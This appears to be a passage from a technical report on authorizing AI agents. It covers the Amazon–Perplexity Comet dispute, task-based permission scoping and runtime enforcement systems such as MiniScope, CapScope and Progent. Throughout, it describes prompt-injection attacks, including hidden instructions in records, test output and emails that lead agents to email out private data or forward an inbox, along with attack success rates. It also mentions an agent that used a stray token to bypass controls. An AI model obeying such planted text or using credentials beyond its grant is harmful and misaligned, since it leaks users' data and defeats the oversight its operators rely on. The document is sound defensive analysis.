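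In a public statement, Amazon argued that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It said food delivery apps do this with restaurants. Kaba's letter gives more specific reasons. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon says it can't manage the security risks of an agent that evades identification. Kaba also cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, and complains that the assistant may not choose the best price and doesn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery.

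Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations, including Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that the user visits Amazon and Perplexity only supplies a tool. It says that if a website could use an anti-hacking law to forbid such tools, it could also forbid password managers and screen readers. EFF also notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices with other shops. EFF further argues that most of Amazon's pages are open to anyone, but this helps Perplexity less when its assistant buys through a customer's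 account.

Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Comet may have copied Chrome's User-Agent string simply so that websites would work properly. Educated Guesswork explains that some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browsers imitate one another. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". But compatibility doesn't explain why Perplexity refused to identify the assistant when Amazon asked. With Web Bot Auth, a browser could keep the familiar string for compatibility and identify its agent in the signature. Perplexity would still have had a commercial reason not to sign, since Amazon had also asked it to remove the store from Comet.

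On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

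On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed them. It distinguished an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm comparatively weak.

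The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The injunction remains lifted, and the August ruling sent the case back to the district court.

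The ruling concerns two anti-hacking laws and one agent design, and does not establish a right to use an undeclared agent. The court said that a company might be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted a website directly. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post what this means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead. If the law treats the analyst as the person who visited the website, the analyst has more reason to want a record of what the assistant did there.

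### When to require disclosure

Accountability is the best reason to require an agent to identify itself separately from its user. Like an employer, the supplier needs a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's, and a way to stop the agent without locking out the user.

An agent can disclose that it is an agent without revealing much about its user. With Web Bot Auth, the supplier learns who published the signing key, which for a widely used browser reveals little about the analyst. A small company that signs with its own domain reveals more, because the supplier can see where the user works. Behavioural detection is more intrusive, since the website has to record how every visitor clicks and types, including those not using an agent.

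The harm comes mainly from what websites do with the information. For someone who can't see the page or use a mouse, an agent may be the easiest way to shop, so a website that blocks all declared agents may shut that person out. If the website asks why they use an agent, answering could force them to reveal a disability. A shop can also use disclosure to exclude tools that compare its prices with a competitor's. Goldman accepts that websites need to fend off hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

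Blocking every declared agent would also give developers a reason to hide theirs. Amazon asked Perplexity both to identify its assistant and to remove the store from Comet, which gave Perplexity little reason to cooperate. Developers would probably declare more of their agents if a public website let those agents do most of what a customer may do. The website could still limit how fast the agents work and require a person's approval for payments and account changes.

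An employer can be stricter on its own systems because it controls both those systems and the computers its staff use. It can require agents to present their own tokens, and it can block browser assistants from payroll except for staff who need them for accessibility. But it has to give the analyst an approved agent that can do the job, or the analyst may go back to the one in the browser.

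## Working out the smallest scope for a task

Each time someone starts the billing agent, the company's systems must determine what the agent may do for that person and that task. Booth and colleagues asked how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. A company doesn't need to predict every action. It can't know in advance which usage records the agent will open or how often it will run the query, but it can easily tell that the repair needs no payroll files. Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an initial grant must support useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. For most tasks, this means letting the agent read slightly more than it may turn out to need, while strictly limiting what it may change, delete or send.

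### Why roles are too wide

A role covers what a job may require over months. The analyst's role must cover month-end reports, audits, budget reviews and the occasional correction, while the March repair may take the agent ten minutes. Companies accept this mismatch for people because nobody has time to design new permissions each time an employee starts a task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions before work begins.

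*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes two agents in an engineering department. One summarises a short document and the other investigates a fault in the live system, but both have the same access because they share a role.

A second paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), measures the difference using 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions a weight of 3, eight others 2 and the last three 1, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. On 100 tasks held back for testing, limiting agents to their department's role cut this score by an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Adding a model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the average reduction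 to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

Both percentages are measured against agents that hold every permission in the company. The task model removed 78.3% of the permissions that roles left in place. The score also counts removed permissions that the task needed, and 23% of the tasks lost at least one of these. The experiment is good evidence that roles grant more permissions than tasks need, but it doesn't show that the model was ready to set permissions by itself.

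### Calculating effective authority

Effective authority combines four things:

```
effective authority =
  (user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task grant) − prohibitions
```

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in every set. The user's permissions cover everything the delegating user may do. The agent's ceiling is the most that this agent may do, whoever runs it. The task grant covers the current task only. Prohibitions are the organisation's rules, which apply to everyone and may forbid certain combinations. Noyan uses a similar formula, with a single role ceiling in place of separate limits for the user and the agent. Ibrahim and Li apply their delegation rules together with a company's existing access rules, so an agent must satisfy both.

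Suppose three people can start the March repair, and the request includes emailing the corrected report to an outside accountant:

| Permission | Trainee | Analyst | Administrator | Agent's ceiling | Task grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read usage records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the monthly query | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the monthly query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
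| Write the billing report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send email outside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open payroll files | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete usage records | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Create new users | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The company also has a rule that an agent able to read usage records may not send email outside.

If the analyst starts the agent, five permissions appear in all three sets. The rule removes email, which leaves reading the records, editing the query, running it and writing the report. If the administrator starts it, the agent gets the same four permissions, although the administrator holds all eight. If the trainee starts it, the agent can find the fault but cannot correct the query, because the trainee cannot either.

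The agent therefore never has more permissions than its user. If an administrator takes over the trainee's request, the agent regains permission to edit but stays within its ceiling and the task grant. Without those limits, someone who had hidden an instruction in a usage record could wait for a user with broad permissions to run the agent, and so exploit all of that user's permissions.

An agent that runs on a schedule has no user to limit it, so the first set drops out of the formula. Noyan suggests giving such an agent a ceiling tied to its own service identity. That ceiling should be tighter than one for an agent that always works for a user.

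The smallest scope can also change during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that a firm has tested only under certain market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the firm could reduce the agent's trading limits or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The formula covers only the permissions a company knows about, so it would not have included the stray token that the PocketOS agent found. An agent may also gain access indirectly. If the monthly query runs under a service account that can open payroll files, an agent allowed to edit the query could use it to read those files. The company should run the edited query with the agent's own effective authority, or remove payroll access from the service account.

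### Writing a template or learning from past runs

The task grant is the hardest set to work out. There are at least five ways to derive one, and each can fail for different reasons.

| Method | Starting point | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A person's list of what the task needs | The author's foresight |
| Past runs | Logs of the permissions that an agent used | The choice of runs |
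| Agent's plan | The calls that the agent intends to make | The services' documentation and the user's approval |
| Matching by a model | The user's request | The model and the descriptions of the tools |
| Ceiling from trusted input | The request and a list of file names | The software that sets and checks the limits |

Someone who knows the task writes a template by listing the task's steps, identifying the operation and resource each step needs, and adding limits such as an end time. A colleague reviews the template, and the company reuses it whenever the task comes up. The author needs to understand the services involved, and someone has to update the template whenever the task changes. But a reviewer can read the template, and nothing the agent encounters can alter it.

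*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested hand-written scopes on simulated tasks such as paying a bill. The researchers set each scope from the original task files, before adding any malicious text, and compared it with broad access. The results, from 96 runs with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, only weakly supported the scopes. The agent never reached the malicious text in a refund task, and it never succeeded in a task about changing a rent payment.

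The second method replaces the author's list with a record of what the agent did. The company runs the agent with wider access on test data, logs every permission it uses, and grants only those permissions from then on. Noyan proposes a cautious version, observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps its full role and the system records each action that a narrower scope would have blocked. Noyan's experiments used labelled task descriptions, so they don't show how well this works with a running agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a related tool, SkillScope, which replays tasks to check whether an agent's reusable instructions and code do more than the tasks require. Its results depend on which tasks it replays.

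Logs can miss permissions that a task rarely needs. If one repair in 20 requires an archived usage file, the chance that 30 independent runs include no such repair is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A scope based on those runs would seem complete but fail when a repair required the file. Logs can also include permissions the task doesn't need. If the agent opened a customer list out of confusion, the log would record that it used the permission, and a person would have to notice that it had no reason to. Runs that contain an attack should be excluded.

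### MiniScope: permissions from the agent's plan

A third method determines the scope after the agent has planned its work. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the agent's list of planned calls and calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them.

1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation to learn which operations each scope permits. If every operation in one scope also appears in another, it treats the second scope as broader.
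2. The user makes a request, and the agent submits its planned calls.
3. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits every call, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Scopes that the user has already granted stay in the set.
4. It asks the user to approve any new scopes, for one use, for the session or permanently.
5. It checks each call and attaches the user's real credential only if the granted scopes permit the call. The agent never receives that credential.

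Step 3 is an integer linear program, a standard way to choose the cheapest set of yes-or-no options that satisfies a list of requirements:

```
minimise   the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s

so that    for each planned call, the sum of x(s) over the
           scopes that permit it is at least 1

where      x(s) is 1 if the scope is granted and 0 if not
```

Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately may permit more operations than choosing scopes for the whole task. Suppose the agent needs to read a monthly total and download a file. A "summary" scope permits the first call and three other operations, an "export" scope permits the second call and three different operations, and a "reports" scope permits both calls and three others. Choosing separately gives the agent "summary" and "export", which together permit eight operations. The program chooses "reports", which permits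 five. Such overlaps are common. Zhu and colleagues found more than one way to get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar.

MiniScope was tested on about 2,600 invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, AI models chose scopes using the same plans and documentation. Commercial models such as GPT-5 found the best set in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. The best set was defined as the answer from MiniScope's own solver, so no model could outscore MiniScope. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The speed results may stay valid longer. MiniScope added at most about 7% to the time a task took, whereas asking a model could take longer than the task itself.

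Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes permitting 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the connector offered only reading.

MiniScope finds the smallest scope for the agent's plan, which may not be the smallest for the task. If hidden text leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope will calculate the smallest scope that includes deletion and rely on the user to notice and refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were, and someone asked that often may stop reading the confirmation prompts. MiniScope also does not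 stop a misled agent that stays within its granted scopes.

A different plan may need less access for the same job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that can either process records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. The second plan requires permission to disclose the records, and calculating its smallest scope doesn't show that the first plan avoids the disclosure.

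A task may have more than one smallest scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. One scope might let the billing agent read every month's usage records, while another lets it read and edit only March's. Neither scope contains the other. A company worried about privacy may prefer the March scope, while one worried about mistakes may prefer the read-only scope.

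MiniScope ranks scopes by counting the operations they permit, which ignores how much data each scope exposes. It therefore ranks some Google Calendar scopes for a restricted group of events as broader than the scope for reading all events, because they permit more operations. The count also gives deleting a record the same weight as reading one. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, and a company should use one that gives more weight to deletion and outside communication.

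### Matching scopes to the request with a model

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, which may already be wrong. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses the original words of the user's request instead. A trusted program between the user and the agent sends a copy of the request to the authorization server. When the agent later asks for scopes, the server compares them with that copy and issues a token only for those that fit.

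Researchers tried two ways to compare the requested tool with the task. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task. The system converts this description and those of all available tools into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It approves the agent's choice if that tool's description is the closest match to the ideal one and similar enough to it. In the second, the server asks a language model, separately for each requested tool, whether the tool suits the task.

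To test these methods, El Helou and colleagues collected 352 tools from 12 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They simulated agents requesting both the right tools and the wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools (80%) came from the same server as the right one, which made them harder to reject.

| Method and task | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
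|---|---|---|
| Closest description, one tool | 77% | 55% |
| Asking a model, one tool | 96% | 99% |
| Asking a model, two tools | 86% | 82% |
| Asking a model, three tools | 72% | 57% |

The last row is worse than it looks, because a task usually fails if any of its tools is missing. If each of three tools has a 57% chance of approval, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all three are approved is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar result, with the rate of wrongful refusals reaching 78% when they combined the decisions for three-tool tasks.

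On another dataset, GPT-4o approved 86% of the needed tools even for three-tool tasks. Those tasks often spelled out each action, whereas the new ones left the model to infer them. An analyst would therefore get better results from "read the March usage records, correct the monthly query and run it again" than from "fix the totals". GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one may infer the steps more reliably.

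Noyan's task model, which predicts the whole set of permissions from the task description, has a similar trade-off. A small model trained on 500 examples denied a needed permission on 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, had rates of 11% and 42%. The small model is safer but interrupts more work. Noyan decided before the experiments that a usable system must deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

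These methods rely on the model that makes the decision, the tool descriptions and the program that copies the request. They also rely on the request containing no instructions planted by someone else. If the analyst pastes in a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction, the model may treat the instruction as part of the task.

### CapScope: a ceiling from trusted input

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that divide work among several sub-agents. CapScope deals with hidden instructions by setting the limits before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written.

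1. A language model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run.
2. Ordinary software checks the proposal and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. It stores the ceiling where the agent cannot change it.
3. When the main agent gives work to a sub-agent, it proposes permissions for that step. The software removes any that exceed the ceiling.
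4. Before every action, the software checks the permissions of the particular agent that requested it.

One sub-agent might be allowed to run the tests and another to edit the code. If the test results contain a hidden instruction to replace a security key, the sub-agent that reads them can't carry it out because it has no permission to edit anything.

Bouras and colleagues gave agents five small Python programs to repair. They hid an instruction in one of five places, such as a comment in the code or the output of a test, and ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions. This came to 300 runs, or 75 for each set of permissions.

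| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One scope for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The shared scope fitted the task and came from trusted input, yet 33 attacks succeeded. The repair required permission to edit code, so the shared scope also gave that permission to the agent that read the hidden instruction. Most of the improvement came from dividing the permissions among the agents.

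The same division would help with the March repair. One agent could read the usage records, including description fields that outsiders can write, and report the likely fault. Another could edit the query without opening the records. The first agent's report might still contain a hidden instruction, so the second agent's permissions also need to be narrow.

CapScope caused only some of its seven failed repairs. In two, the ceiling left out a file that the task had to change. In two others, the agent running the tests worked out the right correction, but the job never reached the agent that could make it. The other three repairs were correct but ran out of time. Agents often repeated a blocked action, which accounts for some of the extra time. The average also includes five runs that reached the 15-minute limit, and the median was 208 seconds.

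All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the main agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that hidden text can influence how the main agent describes a step, and so which permissions it passes on, although these stay within the ceiling. CapScope also relies on file names being harmless and on its software detecting every action. It doesn't prevent leaks through permitted actions, since an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy private data between them. The test was also limited to small repairs with one model, and a long project would probably need more unforeseen permissions.

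A main agent may also learn to give sub-agents only the access they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this with tools and folders. In one example, three sub-agents examined satellite images, survey data and a legal definition to check a boundary change. The trained model gave each sub-agent narrower access than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. Such training could reduce excess access within an upper limit, but software outside the model should still set that limit.

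The best starting point for a recurring task such as the billing repair is a template that someone has checked against logs of past runs. An unfamiliar task needs a limit on its permissions, set from trusted input, and a person should approve anything beyond that limit. A model can save a template's author some work by predicting which permissions a task needs, but the error rates above are too high for the model to make the final decision on access to payroll or live customer data.

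### Writing the scope down

Once the company has worked out a scope, it has to express it in a form that the service can check. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label:

```
"scope": "query.edit"
```

This permits any edit to any query the user can edit. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a bank transfer, where a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob.

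Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, replace the label with a structured description. An invented one for the March repair might contain this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "billing-query",
    "identifier": "monthly-billing",
    "actions": ["read", "edit"],
    "max_edits": 3,
    "not_after": "2026-04-02T18:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

- "type" tells the service which kind of permission this is and how to interpret the other fields.
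- "identifier" names the one query that the agent may use.
- "actions" lists what it may do with that query.
- "max_edits" limits it to three changes.
- "not_after" ends the permission at 18:00 UTC on 2 April 2026. The token may expire earlier, and the agent can then ask for another until that time.

The standard defines the first three names. The company would have to define the last two and make sure the query service enforces them, because a service that ignored "max_edits" would accept a hundred changes.

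The service must also count edits to enforce the limit on them, because a signed token stays the same after each use. In an early trial for *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, an agent with a static scope made the same legitimate payment twice. The scope permitted payments to that recipient but did not limit their number.

A detailed description cannot always list the exact operations in advance. The analyst does not know which line of the query is wrong, so the scope has to allow edits in general. *Beyond OAuth* objects that if each call needs its own detailed permission, the user has to confirm every step. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes instead that submitting a task should by itself authorize only the operations the task implies. But as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a request can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may imply more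 than the user intended.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* separates limits on the task from limits on resources. For open-ended work, resource limits are more practical. The company can name the one query and the one folder the agent may use, limit the number of changes, and let the agent decide how to work within those limits. It should also limit what the service sends back. If the agent needs only department totals, the service can leave out customers' names so that the agent can't reveal them.

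### When the scope is too narrow

A scope that omits a necessary permission blocks legitimate work. If a company gave agents 50 tasks a day and denied a needed permission on 21% of them, the rate for Noyan's small model, about ten tasks a day would fail or wait for someone. After a week of this, an analyst with a deadline may give the agent a personal login, and the agent would again have all of the analyst's access. Zhu and colleagues note that people who set up their own agents often grant too much access because the right permissions are hard to work out.

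*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging a system by its wrongful refusals, its delays and the effort it requires from users, as well as by the attacks it stops. The company can make refusals less disruptive by telling the analyst which permission is missing and who can add it. The approver should add only that permission, and only for that task. If the same request keeps coming up, the template is probably wrong and somebody should correct it.

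Starting in observe-only mode would reveal many of these gaps before they stop any work. The agents keep their wide access in the meantime, so this stage needs an end date.

### When a service offers no narrower token

A company can choose only from the scopes that a service offers. Among the applications that Zhu and colleagues studied, Slack had 84 scopes for 247 operations, while Google Storage had 5 for 81. Even when a service offers many scopes, their names may be misleading. Microsoft's "Mail.Read" looks like a smaller version of "Mail.ReadWrite", but it permits some operations that "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't, so an administrator has to check the list of operations each scope permits.

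The intermediary program that holds the agent's credentials can apply the company's own, narrower rules, as MiniScope does. This protects the company only if the agent has no other route to the service.

Another solution is to reduce what the token can reach. The company could copy the March usage records into a separate project and give the agent a token for that project alone. The token might still allow deletion, but the agent could delete only the copy. This works well for analysis but less well for a task that must change live data. If neither solution is possible, the agent can prepare the change and a person can make it. The extra work is justified when a service's only token can delete the production database.

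### Permissions that are harmful together

A scope can contain only necessary permissions and still be dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate externally. In the billing example, the usage records are private, outsiders can write in their description fields, and the agent can send email. An outsider could hide an instruction in a description field that gets the agent to email private records out, which is why the company's rule removed email even though the analyst had asked for it.

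Noyan wrote three such rules for the fictional company:

| If an agent can | The rule removes | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Read the database and make web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Read the database and send outside email | Outside email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
| Read uploaded files and make web requests | Web requests | None |

The exemptions exist because some departments need the combination for ordinary work, such as finance writing to auditors and suppliers. When Noyan removed the exemptions, the rules took away a permission on seven of the 100 test tasks, and the task model had correctly granted it in six of them. But the exemptions leave the combination available in the departments that use it most, where a hidden instruction could do the most harm.

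A more precise permission may avoid this choice. The company could let the billing agent send the finished report only to the accountant's preset address. In a hypothetical version of the task model, Noyan used a fixed list to decide on outside email. The share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision improved. An approved address doesn't guarantee that the report contains only what it should, so a person may still need to read it before the agent sends it.

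Noyan's rules removed nothing while the task model was working, because the model never granted a forbidden combination of permissions. Noyan then tested the rules without the model, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In Data and Analytics, 28 of 90 tasks failed because they needed web requests. None of them needed to read an uploaded file, but the department's role included that permission, which was enough to trigger the rule.

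Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that blocks one permission only after the agent has used the other would, in principle, have let those 56 continue. Noyan recommends this rule but did not test it. It requires a record of what the agent has done, so it has to be enforced by run-time checks.

The dangerous permissions may also be spread across a company's agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how such permissions can combine. If the billing agent can't send email but can pass text to a correspondence agent that can, a hidden instruction might use both agents to get the data out. The data could also get out if the billing agent writes its report to a folder that outside accountants can open. Before approving a scope, a reviewer should therefore find out who can read what the agent writes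 and what those readers can do with it.

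## Enforcing the scope while the agent works

A scope limits the billing agent only if something checks the agent's calls against it and blocks those that don't fit. Suppose the agent has found the fault in the March figures and wants to correct the monthly query. The model writes a structured request, and several programs handle it before anything changes:

1. The agent's framework, the software that runs the model and passes on its requests, reads the name of the tool ("edit_query") and its arguments, which are the name of the query and the new text.
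2. A gateway, an intermediary between the company's agents and its tools, identifies the agent, its user and the task. It looks up the current scope and decides whether to let the call through.
3. The tool, often an MCP server, turns the call into a request to the query service.
4. The query service checks the token and its own rules, changes the query and records the edit.

### Where to check a call

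Any of these four programs could refuse the call, but they have different information and each can miss something.

| Place | What a check there can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The user's request and every call the framework handles | Commands that reach a service without going through the framework |
| Gateway | The agent's identity, the task's scope and calls by other agents on the same task | Tools built into the agent, and direct connections to a service |
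| Tool | The exact operation and its arguments | Other tools that reach the same data |
| Resource | Every request for that resource, whatever its route | The user's task, and what the agent did in other services |

An agent that can run commands may bypass the first three checks by sending its own request to the service, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. Only the resource receives every request, but it may lack the information to evaluate them. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company records this permission correctly, then issues a token that allows the agent to send any mail. The mail service checks the token properly, but because the token doesn't limit recipients, the service delivers a message to Bob.

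A company should therefore have each resource enforce the limits it can check, and use a gateway for limits that depend on the task or on several services. It should also block routes that bypass these controls. Zhou and Zhang describe tools for this, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines MCP servers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts such confinement in a separate layer from the checks on calls between agents and tools.

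### Why an instruction is not a permission boundary

Many developers tell an agent to "always ask before deleting", but nothing forces the model to obey. It is more likely to disobey if it also reads a hidden instruction to do the opposite. Muruaga argues in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that an approval step written into a prompt is not equivalent to one that software enforces outside the model.

Muruaga cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a test in which attackers made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is too high for a permission boundary. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Someone who can write in the description fields of usage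 records could easily make 200 attempts.

Instructions are still useful. An agent that knows its limits wastes less time on calls that the gateway will refuse.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checking program between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. In simplified notation, an invented policy for the March repair might be:

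```
allow   read_usage   when month == "2026-03"
allow   edit_query   when name == "monthly-billing"
forbid  edit_query   when new_text matches "payroll"
allow   run_query    when name == "monthly-billing"
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent can edit the monthly query unless the new text mentions payroll, and it cannot delete anything, because no rule allows deletion. Searching for a word is a crude safeguard, since a query might reach the payroll files under another name. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The check doesn't use an AI model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

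A model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

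Progent treats these proposals differently depending on whether they widen the policy. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not:

```
narrowing:  allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old)   → apply automatically
expansion:  any other change              → ask for approval
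```

The limit on Slack posts takes effect immediately. Permission to read email needs approval, and so would permission to forward the inbox, even if the hidden instruction had led the model to propose it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden instructions in the data.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
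| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a careful reviewer | 0% |

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with every expansion approved. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

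The main results used GPT-4o, which is now old. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks on its own, and Progent reduced its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. In the runs where every expansion was approved, the solver blocked nothing, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. For the last row, the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would recognise a malicious address. That row shows what ideal review could achieve, and a busy analyst might achieve less.

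*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that handwritten Progent policies are error-prone and that automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver solves the second problem only if someone rejects updates that wrongly expand the agent's permissions.

Later systems use information that a Progent rule does not. Zhou and Zhang's ToolFence also checks where a sensitive argument came from, so it could accept an email address that the analyst typed and reject the same address from a usage record. VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the whole session. In a comparison on AgentDojo, both Muruaga's system and an earlier version of Progent with handwritten policies stopped every attack, and Progent's agents had a task completion rate 1.6 percentage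 points higher. Muruaga's system can express more kinds of rule, but this test didn't show that it was safer.

### Permissions that have gone stale

Checking each call does little good if the check reuses an earlier authorization decision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent that sorts tickets and fetches account information. The agent's owner adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on saved authorization decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The agent is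 also poorly isolated from other agents, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

The guidance recommends verifying identity and authorization for every request. That would not be enough on its own here, because if the policy still granted broad access, a fresh check would produce the same result as the saved one. The check also has to use facts that change, such as which ticket is open, which customer it concerns and whether anyone has withdrawn the access. It could then block a change to one customer's account while the agent was working on another customer's ticket.

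An approval can also become outdated while the work waits in a queue. Shajari describes a trading order that a system approves under version 41 of an agent's authority. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. A worker that relied on the earlier approval would submit an order the agent is no longer authorized to place. Shajari's system compares the versions just before submission and rejects the order because they differ. The comparison has to happen where the action takes effect, because a check at the start of the queue can't account for later changes.

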